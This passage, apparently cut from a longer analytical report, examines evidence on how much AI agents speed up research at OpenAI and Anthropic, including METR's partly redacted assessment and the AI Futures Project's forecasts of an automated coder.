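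The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its supply of computing had also grown a lot. Total activity can also reveal little about work on the strongest models. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted the use of GPT-6 Astra because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, but researchers shifted to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline, so total computing for reinforcement learning hardly changed.

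One of OpenAI's simpler observations may be more informative. Fewer researchers now post in an internal channel where they used to ask other teams for technical help. Attendance has also fallen at several teams' office hours for such questions, and one team has stopped holding them. Better documentation or more experienced staff could also explain these declines. But this evidence doesn't rely on an AI system to judge success, and it is consistent with the high success rate for technical questions.

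### What researchers would give up

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. Asking people what they would give up may make them think harder than asking how many times faster they feel, but the trade was hypothetical.

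These answers imply an uplift. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff does as well as the full team without them, the agents are worth as much as multiplying the staff by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The earlier equal-weight model (labour^0.5 × computing^0.5) converts both answers into total output:

- Giving up 40% of headcount implies that agents multiply the team's output by 1/0.6^0.5, or 1.29.
- Giving up 30% of computing implies that they multiply it by 1/0.7^0.5, or 1.20.

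The two answers would be the same if the exponents were about 0.41 for labour and 0.59 for computing, and agents would then multiply output by 1.23. A labour exponent of 0.41 is within the range that Redwood Research considers plausible.

A gain of 20–30% is far below what the 12x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls would suggest, though the companies and questions differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other. The headcount answer also doesn't measure speed. If extra staff are worth less than faster staff, as Redwood argues, the equivalent speed-up is below 1.7x. On the other hand, team members may have named a low figure because they disliked the idea of losing colleagues. And if respondents assumed they could fall back on older agents, they were valuing only the newest agents' advantage over them.

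Another poll suggests a somewhat higher value. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have OpenAI's newest internal model than a 2024 model plus the help of a mid-career engineer. If each member of a team values the model more than an extra engineer, the model should be worth more than doubling the team, and members should be willing to give up at least half the team to keep it. The median in the larger survey was lower, at 40%, and one likely reason is that an experienced colleague is harder to replace than a newly assigned engineer.

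### Who has the ideas

Agents may speed up researchers' experiments without contributing to their ideas. OpenAI therefore asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with all the main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pre-training researchers said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

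These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to say afterward who contributed what to a conversation. Codex's suggestions may also have had little direct impact. But they are some evidence that the tool has begun to help with a stage of research where it had contributed little before. The same staff complained of its poor research judgement and of "AI slop", low-quality output that they had to check closely, but one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

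In OpenAI's figures on how agents are used, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced up to August. But a plan can be a few sentences long while the code that carries it out fills many pages, so a word count would make even an important contribution to planning look small.

### Whether OpenAI's models improve faster

If agents have greatly accelerated OpenAI's research, its models should be improving faster. But since August 2025, their scores on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by 16.4 points a year, only 17% faster than Epoch's own trend of 14 points. OpenAI's index includes tests that the company developed itself, as TechRadar explains. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* adds that OpenAI's models score higher on this index than on the original. This would exaggerate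 progress only if the gap has grown, because a constant gap raises every score without changing the trend.

OpenAI's trend is hard to reconcile with a pace of 28 points a year throughout the period, which would be double Epoch's figure. But the average could hide a recent doubling, since twelve months at 14 points a year followed by two months at 28 would average 16. Better agents also lead to better models only after a delay, because October's agents can affect only models that OpenAI finishes later. OpenAI's index is therefore good evidence against a large acceleration since mid-2025 but weak evidence about the autumn of 2026.

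### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's research and development Claude carries out, weighting tasks by human working time so that longer tasks count for more. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one case, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, and asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

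Unlike OpenAI's success rate, which covers only delegated tasks, the index covers all of the company's research and development, so it can rise just because staff delegate more. If Claude succeeded at half of the work staff gave it, and they increased the share they delegated from 2% to 50%, the index would rise from 1% to 25%. Staff probably delegate more because Claude has improved, but habit, better software and encouragement from managers could contribute too.

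The threshold can also exaggerate a change. Suppose that on a quarter of tasks, Claude's share of the work rises from 45% to 55%. Claude now does most of each task, so the index could rise by 25 points, although Claude's share of all work has grown by only 2.5 points. The index could also stay flat while Claude takes over much more of many tasks, if it doesn't reach the threshold on any of them.

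Claude produces some of the ratings behind the index. If Anthropic used a newer Claude for the later ratings, and it applied a different standard for what counts as leading, the index would change even if the work did not. Rating the February records again with the August model would show whether this had happened.

Even taken literally, 26% doesn't imply a very large speed-up. If supervising Claude took a tenth of the time people would need to do the tasks it leads, and they did everything else at their old speed, the bottleneck formula gives an overall speed-up of 1/(0.74 + 0.026), or 1.31x. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or lower if supervision takes longer.

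### Shares of AI-written code

Another popular measure is the share of a company's code that AI writes, but this doesn't show how much code the company produces. If Anthropic's staff still wrote as much by hand as they did before the eightfold rise in the code they merge, AI would write seven-eighths of the total, or 88%. The share would also be 88% if total output had stayed the same and AI had replaced seven-eighths of the code that staff wrote by hand.

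AI's share of code becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. Suppose a company's staff write one unit of code a day and AI writes seven. If AI then writes 15 units, total output doubles from 8 to 16, but AI's share rises only from 88% to 94%. A much larger rise in share, from 5% to 50%, would increase output by only 90% if people wrote as much as before. The amount of accepted code is a better guide to acceleration than AI's share, and what the code does is a better guide still, as the comparison of commits with software releases showed.

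### Naam's case against the benchmark trends

Google DeepMind released a chart of success rates by task length alongside its Gemini 4 Argon model in September. The chart covers only one period, so it shows performance at that time but not a trend. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a critique published in November 2026, Naam compares the chart with OpenAI's data and calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

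Naam compares these horizons with projections that convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's 80% horizon, using the rule of thumb mentioned earlier. The projected horizon is 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google, which implies projections of about nine and six hours. He finds a gap of more than 100 times for *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. He concludes that the charts are badly misleading about both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

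Part of the gap in level comes from whose time the studies measure. METR times skilled people who are new to a project. OpenAI defines its bands by the time "a human" would take, and a researcher who knows the code may take much less time. In METR's earlier example, the difference was sixfold. Naam accepts that the factor could be as large as ten but replies that the gaps he finds are larger.

Real tasks are also messier than test tasks, and Redwood estimates that this makes horizons two or three times shorter. If this effect is independent of the speed advantage insiders get from familiarity, the two multiply. Generous factors of three for messiness and ten for familiarity would explain a 30-fold gap, nearly all of Naam's 33-fold one. Factors of two and six would explain a 12-fold gap, leaving a nearly threefold difference unexplained.

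Some tasks are impossible for any agent, because the request is ambiguous or a tool doesn't work. A few of these can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If the curve is about as steep as OpenAI's October figures suggest, this alone would make the horizon about eight times shorter. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure upward for impossible tasks and tool errors, and says his conclusions don't depend much on the size of the adjustment.

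Task selection could make the estimated time horizon too long or too short. Researchers avoid delegating work they expect an agent to fail at, so the horizon on all of their work may be shorter than on delegated work. But they may also do the easiest ten-minute tasks themselves and delegate short tasks mainly when they are stuck, which would make short tasks look unusually hard for agents.

Naam's claim about direct impact is therefore well supported. A benchmark horizon of several hours does not mean that an AI company can safely leave a job of that length to an agent. His claim about slow growth is less well supported, given OpenAI's published rates for March and October. The table shows the results of fitting METR's S-shaped curve to the two time bands in each month, with the bands placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

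| | March | October | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of tasks that agents could complete with 50% success grew almost as fast as on benchmarks, but the length they could complete with 80% success barely grew, which agrees with Naam. This is because their success rate rose sharply on long tasks, while the estimated rate for short tasks hardly changed.

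The 80% row is very uncertain because success rates in both bands are well below 80%, so the curve has to be extrapolated far beyond them. If success on four-to-eight-hour tasks in March had been 15% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have doubled every 4.5 months instead of every 19. Naam's more detailed data include short tasks, so he doesn't have to extrapolate as far. But he relies on only four months of data, and the benchmark trend predicts slightly less than one doubling in that time. On October's curve, doubling the horizon would raise success on 16-minute tasks only from 80% to 86%. A modest shift toward harder requests could cancel that gain.

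Impossible tasks wouldn't explain slow growth if their share stayed constant, since they would shorten every horizon by the same factor. They would explain it if their share grew because researchers made vaguer requests as they came to trust the agents. The remaining failures may also come from a few problems that new models handle no better than old ones. In that case Naam would also be right about the trend, at least for work that has to be reliable.

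The difference between a low level and a slow trend greatly affects forecasts. If OpenAI's 80% horizon starts at 16 minutes, it must double about 7.2 times to reach a 40-hour working week. That would take a little over two and a half years at one doubling every 4.3 months, the pace the index implies, but more than eleven years at one doubling every 19 months.

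## METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is progressing

OpenAI and Anthropic decide which of their internal figures to publish, and outsiders usually can't check them against the original records. Anthropic gave METR more access than most outsiders get, letting METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's work. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also thought that AI probably caused most of the increase. The estimate of the pace comes mainly from test scores, while the claim about the cause depends much more on evidence that Anthropic did not let METR publish.

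### What METR could see and what it could publish

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, and estimates of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models. Mowshowitz reports that it also saw staff numbers, records of which employees had contributed to which advances, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and, partway through, dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety.

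Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. It isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome rapid progress. But while METR was at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called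 for the industry to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The assessment is separate from an arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the arrangement gives six METR employees access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

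### Comparing two slopes

METR measured the pace with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A ratio like this is the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores after a chosen date, divided by the slope of a line fitted to the scores before it.

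With Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic published a line fitted to eight earlier models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, each its most capable at the time. The line rises 13.6 points a year. If METR's earlier slope was similar, a slope 1.9 times as steep would be about 26 points a year, with a confidence interval of about 20 to 38.

A single jump can look like a faster pace if the period after it is short. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's line. If scores had otherwise kept rising by 13.6 points a year, that jump would have brought the year's gain to 19.4 points, or 1.4 times the old pace. Over two years, the same jump would have raised the average pace to only 1.2 times the old one. But at 1.9 times the old pace, scores rise about 12 points more in a year than they would have at the old pace, and Mythos Preview's jump accounts for only about half of that.

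Mowshowitz considers it defensible to read the scores of public models as a one-time jump at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9 times, from 1.7 in the system card (the accompanying technical report) for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. As a hypothetical example of how one more model can raise the estimate, suppose scores rose by 14 points a year before the break, and the latest public model came out nine months after it with a score 18 points higher. That is 24 points a year, or 1.7 times the old pace. If an unreleased model finished training three months later with a score 27 points higher than at the break, the pace would be 27 points a year, or 1.9 times the old one.

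A fair comparison also has to date old and new models in the same way. A public model's release date can be months after its training ended, while an unreleased model has no release date. If the unreleased model in the example came out three months after its training ended, and the analyst used that date, the ratio would be only 1.5.

METR's ratio ranges from 1.1, which would mean that Anthropic had hardly accelerated, to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis. This range shows how much the ratio depends on the method, while the confidence interval shows how uncertain the ratio is under one method. METR combined the scores with its other evidence and said it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Team members disagreed, though most of those who worked on the project settled on about 2.

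The 1.9 is also an average over a year. If Anthropic's pace had risen steadily from 1 to 2.8 times the old pace during that year, it would have averaged 1.9 but ended the year at 2.8. One reason METR gives that its estimate might be too low is that some growth rates have recently increased, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints the opening of METR's report in German.

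### The lower figure for all developers

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. If the pace since October 2025 is the same in both calculations, the earlier trend for all developers must have been about 36% steeper than Anthropic's, because 1.9/1.4 is about 1.36.

METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case the true baseline is steeper and 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may have tuned their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic did, which would explain part of the steeper trend among all developers. In that case, Anthropic's own scores would be the better guide to how much its pace has changed.

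It is also possible that Anthropic accelerated more than its rivals, in which case both ratios could be right, since one describes a company and the other an industry. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen only 17% faster than Epoch's trend. New tests that no developer had trained for would help distinguish these explanations, but only if researchers could also run them on models from 2024.

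### A slow baseline, or catching up

METR's estimate is a ratio of two slopes, so a slow baseline would inflate it, and METR accepts that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace were 20% faster than the baseline, the acceleration would be 1.6 times instead of 1.9. Anthropic's 13.6 points a year is close to Epoch's figure of 14 for the best models from all companies, which suggests that the baseline was not very slow. This is only a rough check, because the two indexes use different benchmarks and Anthropic's line includes some models released after October 2025.

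The baseline may also contain two different trends. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models. Suppose non-reasoning models gain 9 points a year and reasoning models 18, and a company switches to reasoning models halfway through the baseline period. The baseline would then average 13.5 points a year, and the following period would be 1.3 times as fast even if progress had not sped up since the switch. The one-off jump when reasoning models arrived would have the opposite effect, because it would raise the baseline slope. Comparing only reasoning models would avoid both problems, but there would be fewer models to compare.

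Anthropic might also have been catching up. A company behind its rivals can adopt methods that others have already shown to work, so it may progress faster than the leaders without inventing anything faster. If the industry as a whole had accelerated by 1.4 times, catching up could explain up to 0.5 of Anthropic's 0.9 increase, or slightly more than half. But progress from catching up should slow as a company reaches the frontier, and adding Anthropic's newest models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. That is evidence against catching up as the main explanation, though the rise is small compared with the uncertainty.

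### Easily checked tasks

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. AECI consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration may not extend to messier work. If Anthropic's training has always favored checkable tasks to the same degree, this would affect both slopes and might not change their ratio. But if Anthropic has trained more and more on such tasks, the later scores would rise faster than its models' general capability, and the ratio would be too high.

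Some evidence points in the other direction. METR says that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Models are also approaching full marks on most of Anthropic's benchmarks, so their AECI scores increasingly depend on the few tests that are still difficult. One unusual result on those tests can considerably raise or lower the slope.

### Why larger training runs don't explain it

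METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The growth rate matters because, in the equation Ho and colleagues use, compute that grows by the same factor each year adds the same number of points each year. A company can therefore use far more compute every year without progressing any faster.

Their estimates also show how much training compute would have to grow to produce an acceleration of this size by itself. They put the long-term trend at 0.55 units a year, of which about 0.25 came from training compute growing roughly 4.5-fold a year. Progress at 1.9 times that rate would be about 1.05 units a year. If everything else continued at its old pace, training compute would have to supply 0.75 units, so it would have to grow more than 80-fold in a year. Even with their highest estimate of compute's effect, it would have to grow about 50-fold.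 METR didn't need this argument because it saw Anthropic's actual figures, but the argument makes METR's conclusion easier to believe.

If training compute kept adding 0.25 units a year, a 1.9x overall pace would mean that better algorithms, data and other methods together added about 0.79 units a year instead of 0.30, or about 2.7 times as much as before. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute. It expected that an acceleration would require a remarkable increase in other inputs.

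### How METR arrived at 80%

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It did not calculate the figure from a formula. After ruling out training compute, it considered staff interviews, internal surveys, and evidence that Anthropic redacted. The interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but also with other figures, particularly since staff reported a 12x uplift in polls that METR considered very weak evidence.

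The timing suggests that AI was not the only cause. METR thinks that other factors played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Anthropic attributed the jump at Mythos Preview to human research but gave no details. According to Anthropic's automation index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's research and development in February 2026, so an acceleration that began months earlier is very unlikely to have come from work that Claude led. AI could have contributed as an assistant, which is still mainly how it helps. Researchers told METR that AI could not yet make very important contributions on its own to the central parts of model training, though they saw "signs of life".

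To turn the 80% into a speed-up, a forecaster applies it to the increase over the old pace:

pace with AI's contribution alone = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

This is roughly the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues drew from METR's investigation. It is unrelated to the 1.7x in the Haiku 5.5 system card, which measures the total acceleration, regardless of cause.

The next table applies other assumptions about the total and about AI's share of the increase.

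| Total pace | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.24x | 1.3x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.72x | 1.9x |
| 3x | 2x | 2.6x | 3x |

Uncertainty about the pace matters at least as much here as uncertainty about the cause. If the pace had risen only to 1.3x, AI's contribution would be small even if AI caused the whole increase. The calculation also combines the average pace over the past year with AI's share as METR estimated it for October 2026, and the share for the year as a whole was presumably below 80%. With METR's estimate of the current pace, about 2x, the result is 1.8x.

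If Anthropic lost its AI tools and kept its other advantages, its pace would fall from 1.9 to 1.18 times its old pace. By that measure, AI makes the company's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, not 1.72 times.

### Spending on people and experiments

Besides buying more training compute, a company can hire more researchers, pay for better data, and give its staff more compute for experiments. If Anthropic increased these inputs faster than before, its progress might have accelerated considerably without help from AI. Growth at the earlier rate wouldn't be enough, because these inputs were presumably already growing during the baseline period, and diminishing returns offset much of the benefit.

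The equal-weight model from earlier (labour^0.5 × computing^0.5) gives a rough idea of how much this objection could matter. This calculation measures both inputs against what the old trend would have provided, and assumes that all the extra labour comes from AI and all the extra computing for experiments from spending. Because the two effects multiply, it makes sense to divide the increase between them on a logarithmic scale.

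| Experiment computing compared with the old trend | Labour uplift needed for 1.9x | AI's share of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 3.6x | 100% |
| 1.29x | 2.8x | 80% |
| 1.5x | 2.4x | 68% |
| 1.9x | 1.9x | 50% |

In this model, METR's 80% figure is compatible with at most about 29% more experiment computing than the old trend would have provided. Extra hiring would reduce AI's share further, because people would have supplied some of the additional labour.

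METR could examine Anthropic's headcount and computing, so it presumably accounted for both. Readers can't repeat the calculation, because METR's stated confidence concerns training compute, and Anthropic redacted many of the measures METR used for the rest. Part of the gap between METR's 80% and Tadepalli's figure of less than 50% may also come from the earlier question of whether extra computing bought because of AI counts as an effect of AI.

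### What the redacted evidence might contain

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its private case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be true, since people who had seen the evidence reached a conclusion they had not expected. However, METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. There is therefore little reason to think the redacted evidence is conclusive.

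METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a lack of computing power, data or new algorithmic ideas, and saw no evidence of a significant obstacle. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the details, so readers depend almost entirely on METR's judgement on this point.

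The estimated pace should become easier to check once Anthropic releases the models that METR examined, or similar ones. Outside researchers can then test whether the models' scores are as far above the old trend as METR reported. They will still have no comparable way to check how much of the acceleration AI caused.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had been publishing its own estimates for months, and they don't all measure the same thing. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate.

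The private version of that report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was therefore consistent with its central estimate, but readers could not know how close that estimate was to the limit. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

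The system cards that followed gave lower figures. September's card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5x or more, and October's card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7x. METR's estimate of 1.9x came in November. The September figure was a minimum, METR used models that the October figure had left out, and all three figures lie within METR's confidence interval, so the sequence doesn't show that Anthropic's pace rose by a quarter in about six weeks.

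The exact figure matters partly because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages risks from more capable models, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In May, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The November assessment describes this kind of acceleration, in which people still direct the research and AI mostly assists them.

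Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded the day METR published. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

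That is a good reason to withhold research methods, but a weaker reason to withhold every measure of how quickly Anthropic's inputs have grown. McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress, including where it stands against the Responsible Scaling Policy. If that analysis included how much Anthropic's research staff and computing for experiments have grown relative to their earlier trends, outsiders could estimate AI's share without learning which methods Anthropic uses.

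## Turning evidence from tools into forecasts

METR estimated how fast one company was progressing in October 2026. To predict when AI will reach a milestone, a forecaster also has to decide how capable it must be and how far today's systems are from that level. The AI Futures Project publishes its model and its authors' inputs, so readers can check how its dates follow from the evidence.

### Three anchors for one model

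The AI Futures Model expresses capability as effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It projects growth in effective compute, but the forecasters have to supply the amount an Automated Coder needs. Nobody can observe that amount, so the forecasters infer it by extending a trend they can measure now, which they call an anchor.

The original anchor was METR's time horizon. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median forecast of its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from 3 years to 1 year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every 4 months, the lower target alone brings the forecast forward by about 6 months.

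*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls this dependence on a target a huge weakness. It is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree about how much horizon growth will speed up as models improve. Measured horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research found horizons about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks, equivalent to 17 months of growth at the same doubling time, while Naam found much shorter horizons on real research work.

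In August 2026, the group added two anchors, coding uplift and revenue, to its existing one, the time horizon. Each author weights the three anchors, and they give uplift the most weight for two reasons. Uplift measures how much coding AI is worth to a company, which makes it easier to say what level would correspond to an Automated Coder. They also expect the gain (uplift minus one) to grow closer to exponentially with the logarithm of effective compute than the time horizon does. They concede that the time horizon is easier to measure.

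The full model combines the work of human programmers and AI agents, and needs three settings to do so:

- the uplift today
- how the difficulty of coding tasks is spread, which determines whether AI masters most of them at about the same time or leaves a long tail
- the capability at which AI can do all of them without people

The time-horizon and revenue anchors give the last setting directly. With the uplift anchor, the forecasters enter how fast uplift is growing now, and the model calculates the capability an Automated Coder would need.

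### Kokotajlo's inputs

A simpler version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. If the gain keeps doubling at a constant rate:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂(gain needed ÷ gain now)

Kokotajlo estimated current coding uplift at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift needed at 20x. For the 2x, he weighed METR's second trial, the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in April and a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Greenblatt had put the uplift for all AI research labour at 1.7x, and Kokotajlo presumed uplift was higher for coding alone.

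With these inputs, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The table shows the results for other inputs.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
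| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 42 months | March 2030 |
| 1.2x | 10 months | 20x | 66 months | February 2032 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

The uplift needed has the least effect on the forecast. The full model puts it at 32x in the median case, which would add less than 4 months, while the range of plausible starting points, from METR's 1.04x to the staff's 4x, moves the date by 31 months. Forecasters who use the time horizon know roughly where AI is now but disagree about the target. Uplift gives them a better idea of the target, but they have to rely on unreliable self-reports for the starting point, so switching to it has not clearly reduced the overall uncertainty.

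An error in the starting point adds or removes a fixed number of doublings, while an error in the doubling time changes how long every doubling takes. If the true starting point is 1.2x and the true doubling time is 10 months, the Automated Coder arrives almost four years later than Kokotajlo's inputs imply.

His overall median in August was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple formula gives. In the full model, the gain doubles faster as the Automated Coder approaches, and AI speeds up the growth of effective compute. The three authors' overall forecasts still differed widely.

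| Automated Coder by | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Part of the difference comes from how far they trust the model. According to the AI Futures Project, Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Lifland added time for unknown mistakes, as he had with an earlier model, and for the possibility that AI companies will run short of useful training data.

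### Revenue as evidence

For the revenue anchor, the group fitted a curve relating the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. The group then extended the curve to the revenue it expects a company to have when it first builds an Automated Coder.

Suppose a company has revenue of $50 billion a year and a forecaster thinks an Automated Coder will arrive when that revenue reaches $1 trillion. This 20-fold increase corresponds to 19.5 ECI points, which takes about 16 months at 15 points a year. The group expected revenue growth to slow and used a current rate of 5–7x a year instead of 10x. At 5x, the increase takes 22 months.

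The trillion-dollar target is as hard to justify as a time-horizon target. The AI Futures Project itself objected to revenue forecasts in December 2025 because it was unclear what level of revenue would count as human-level AI. Relating revenue to the ECI doesn't solve that problem. If the target were $3 trillion, the company would need another 7 ECI points, which would take nearly 6 months.

Revenue has an advantage over a survey because customers have to spend money, so they are less likely to be careless than people answering a poll. Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. But people pay for the benefit they believe they get. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI made them faster when it slowed them down, and they might have kept paying for it.

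Revenue can also grow without any improvement in the model:

- **Prices.** If a company halves its price and customers use the model four times as much, revenue doubles.
- **Adoption.** A firm that buys a tool for 100 employees and later extends it to 1,000 pays ten times as much for the same tool.
- **Computing for customers.** A company that is short of chips can sell only as much as it can run. If it raises the share of its computing that serves customers from 30% to 60%, it may double its sales.

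An unexplained doubling of revenue would look like 4.5 ECI points, or nearly 4 months of progress. The group knows about these problems and tries to allow for them intuitively when choosing its inputs. The third problem is especially troublesome for forecasts of automated research, because a company whose AI has become very useful for research may keep more computing for itself. Its revenue would then grow more slowly just when its research was speeding up.

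Steve Newman and the AI Futures forecasters argued about revenue on Newman's blog, Second Thoughts, in the spring of 2026. Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that the revenue trend should count for much more than stories about firms that struggle to use AI. Newman replied that combined revenue of about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic was extremely high for such a young technology, but extremely low for models as powerful as the benchmarks implied. These positions are compatible, because the growth of revenue is evidence of rapid progress, while its level suggests that benchmarks overstate how useful the models are.

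### Whether the anchors are independent

Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him basically the same date. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, so he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence.

How much confidence the three forecasts provide together depends on whether they would make the same mistakes. Suppose each has a typical error of 12 months. If the errors are independent, the average of the three has a typical error of about 7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, it is almost 11 months, so the second and third forecasts add very little.

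The correlation is probably high. All three anchors use the same projection of effective compute, so if a chip shortage slows AI progress, all three dates will be too early. The same person also chose the inputs for all three. The group admits that it may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed its existing views, and says that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift inputs. Different people using the same anchors got medians more than two years apart, so the agreement among Kokotajlo's three results reflects his judgement more than the evidence.

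All three anchors also depend heavily on software. Time horizons and coding uplift mostly concern it, and coding tools have brought in much of the recent revenue. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that forecasters' trends rely heavily on what is easy to measure rather than on how close AI is to doing research itself. If coding improves faster than research judgement, all three anchors could be right about the Automated Coder and still be poor guides to automated research.

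### The update of November 2026

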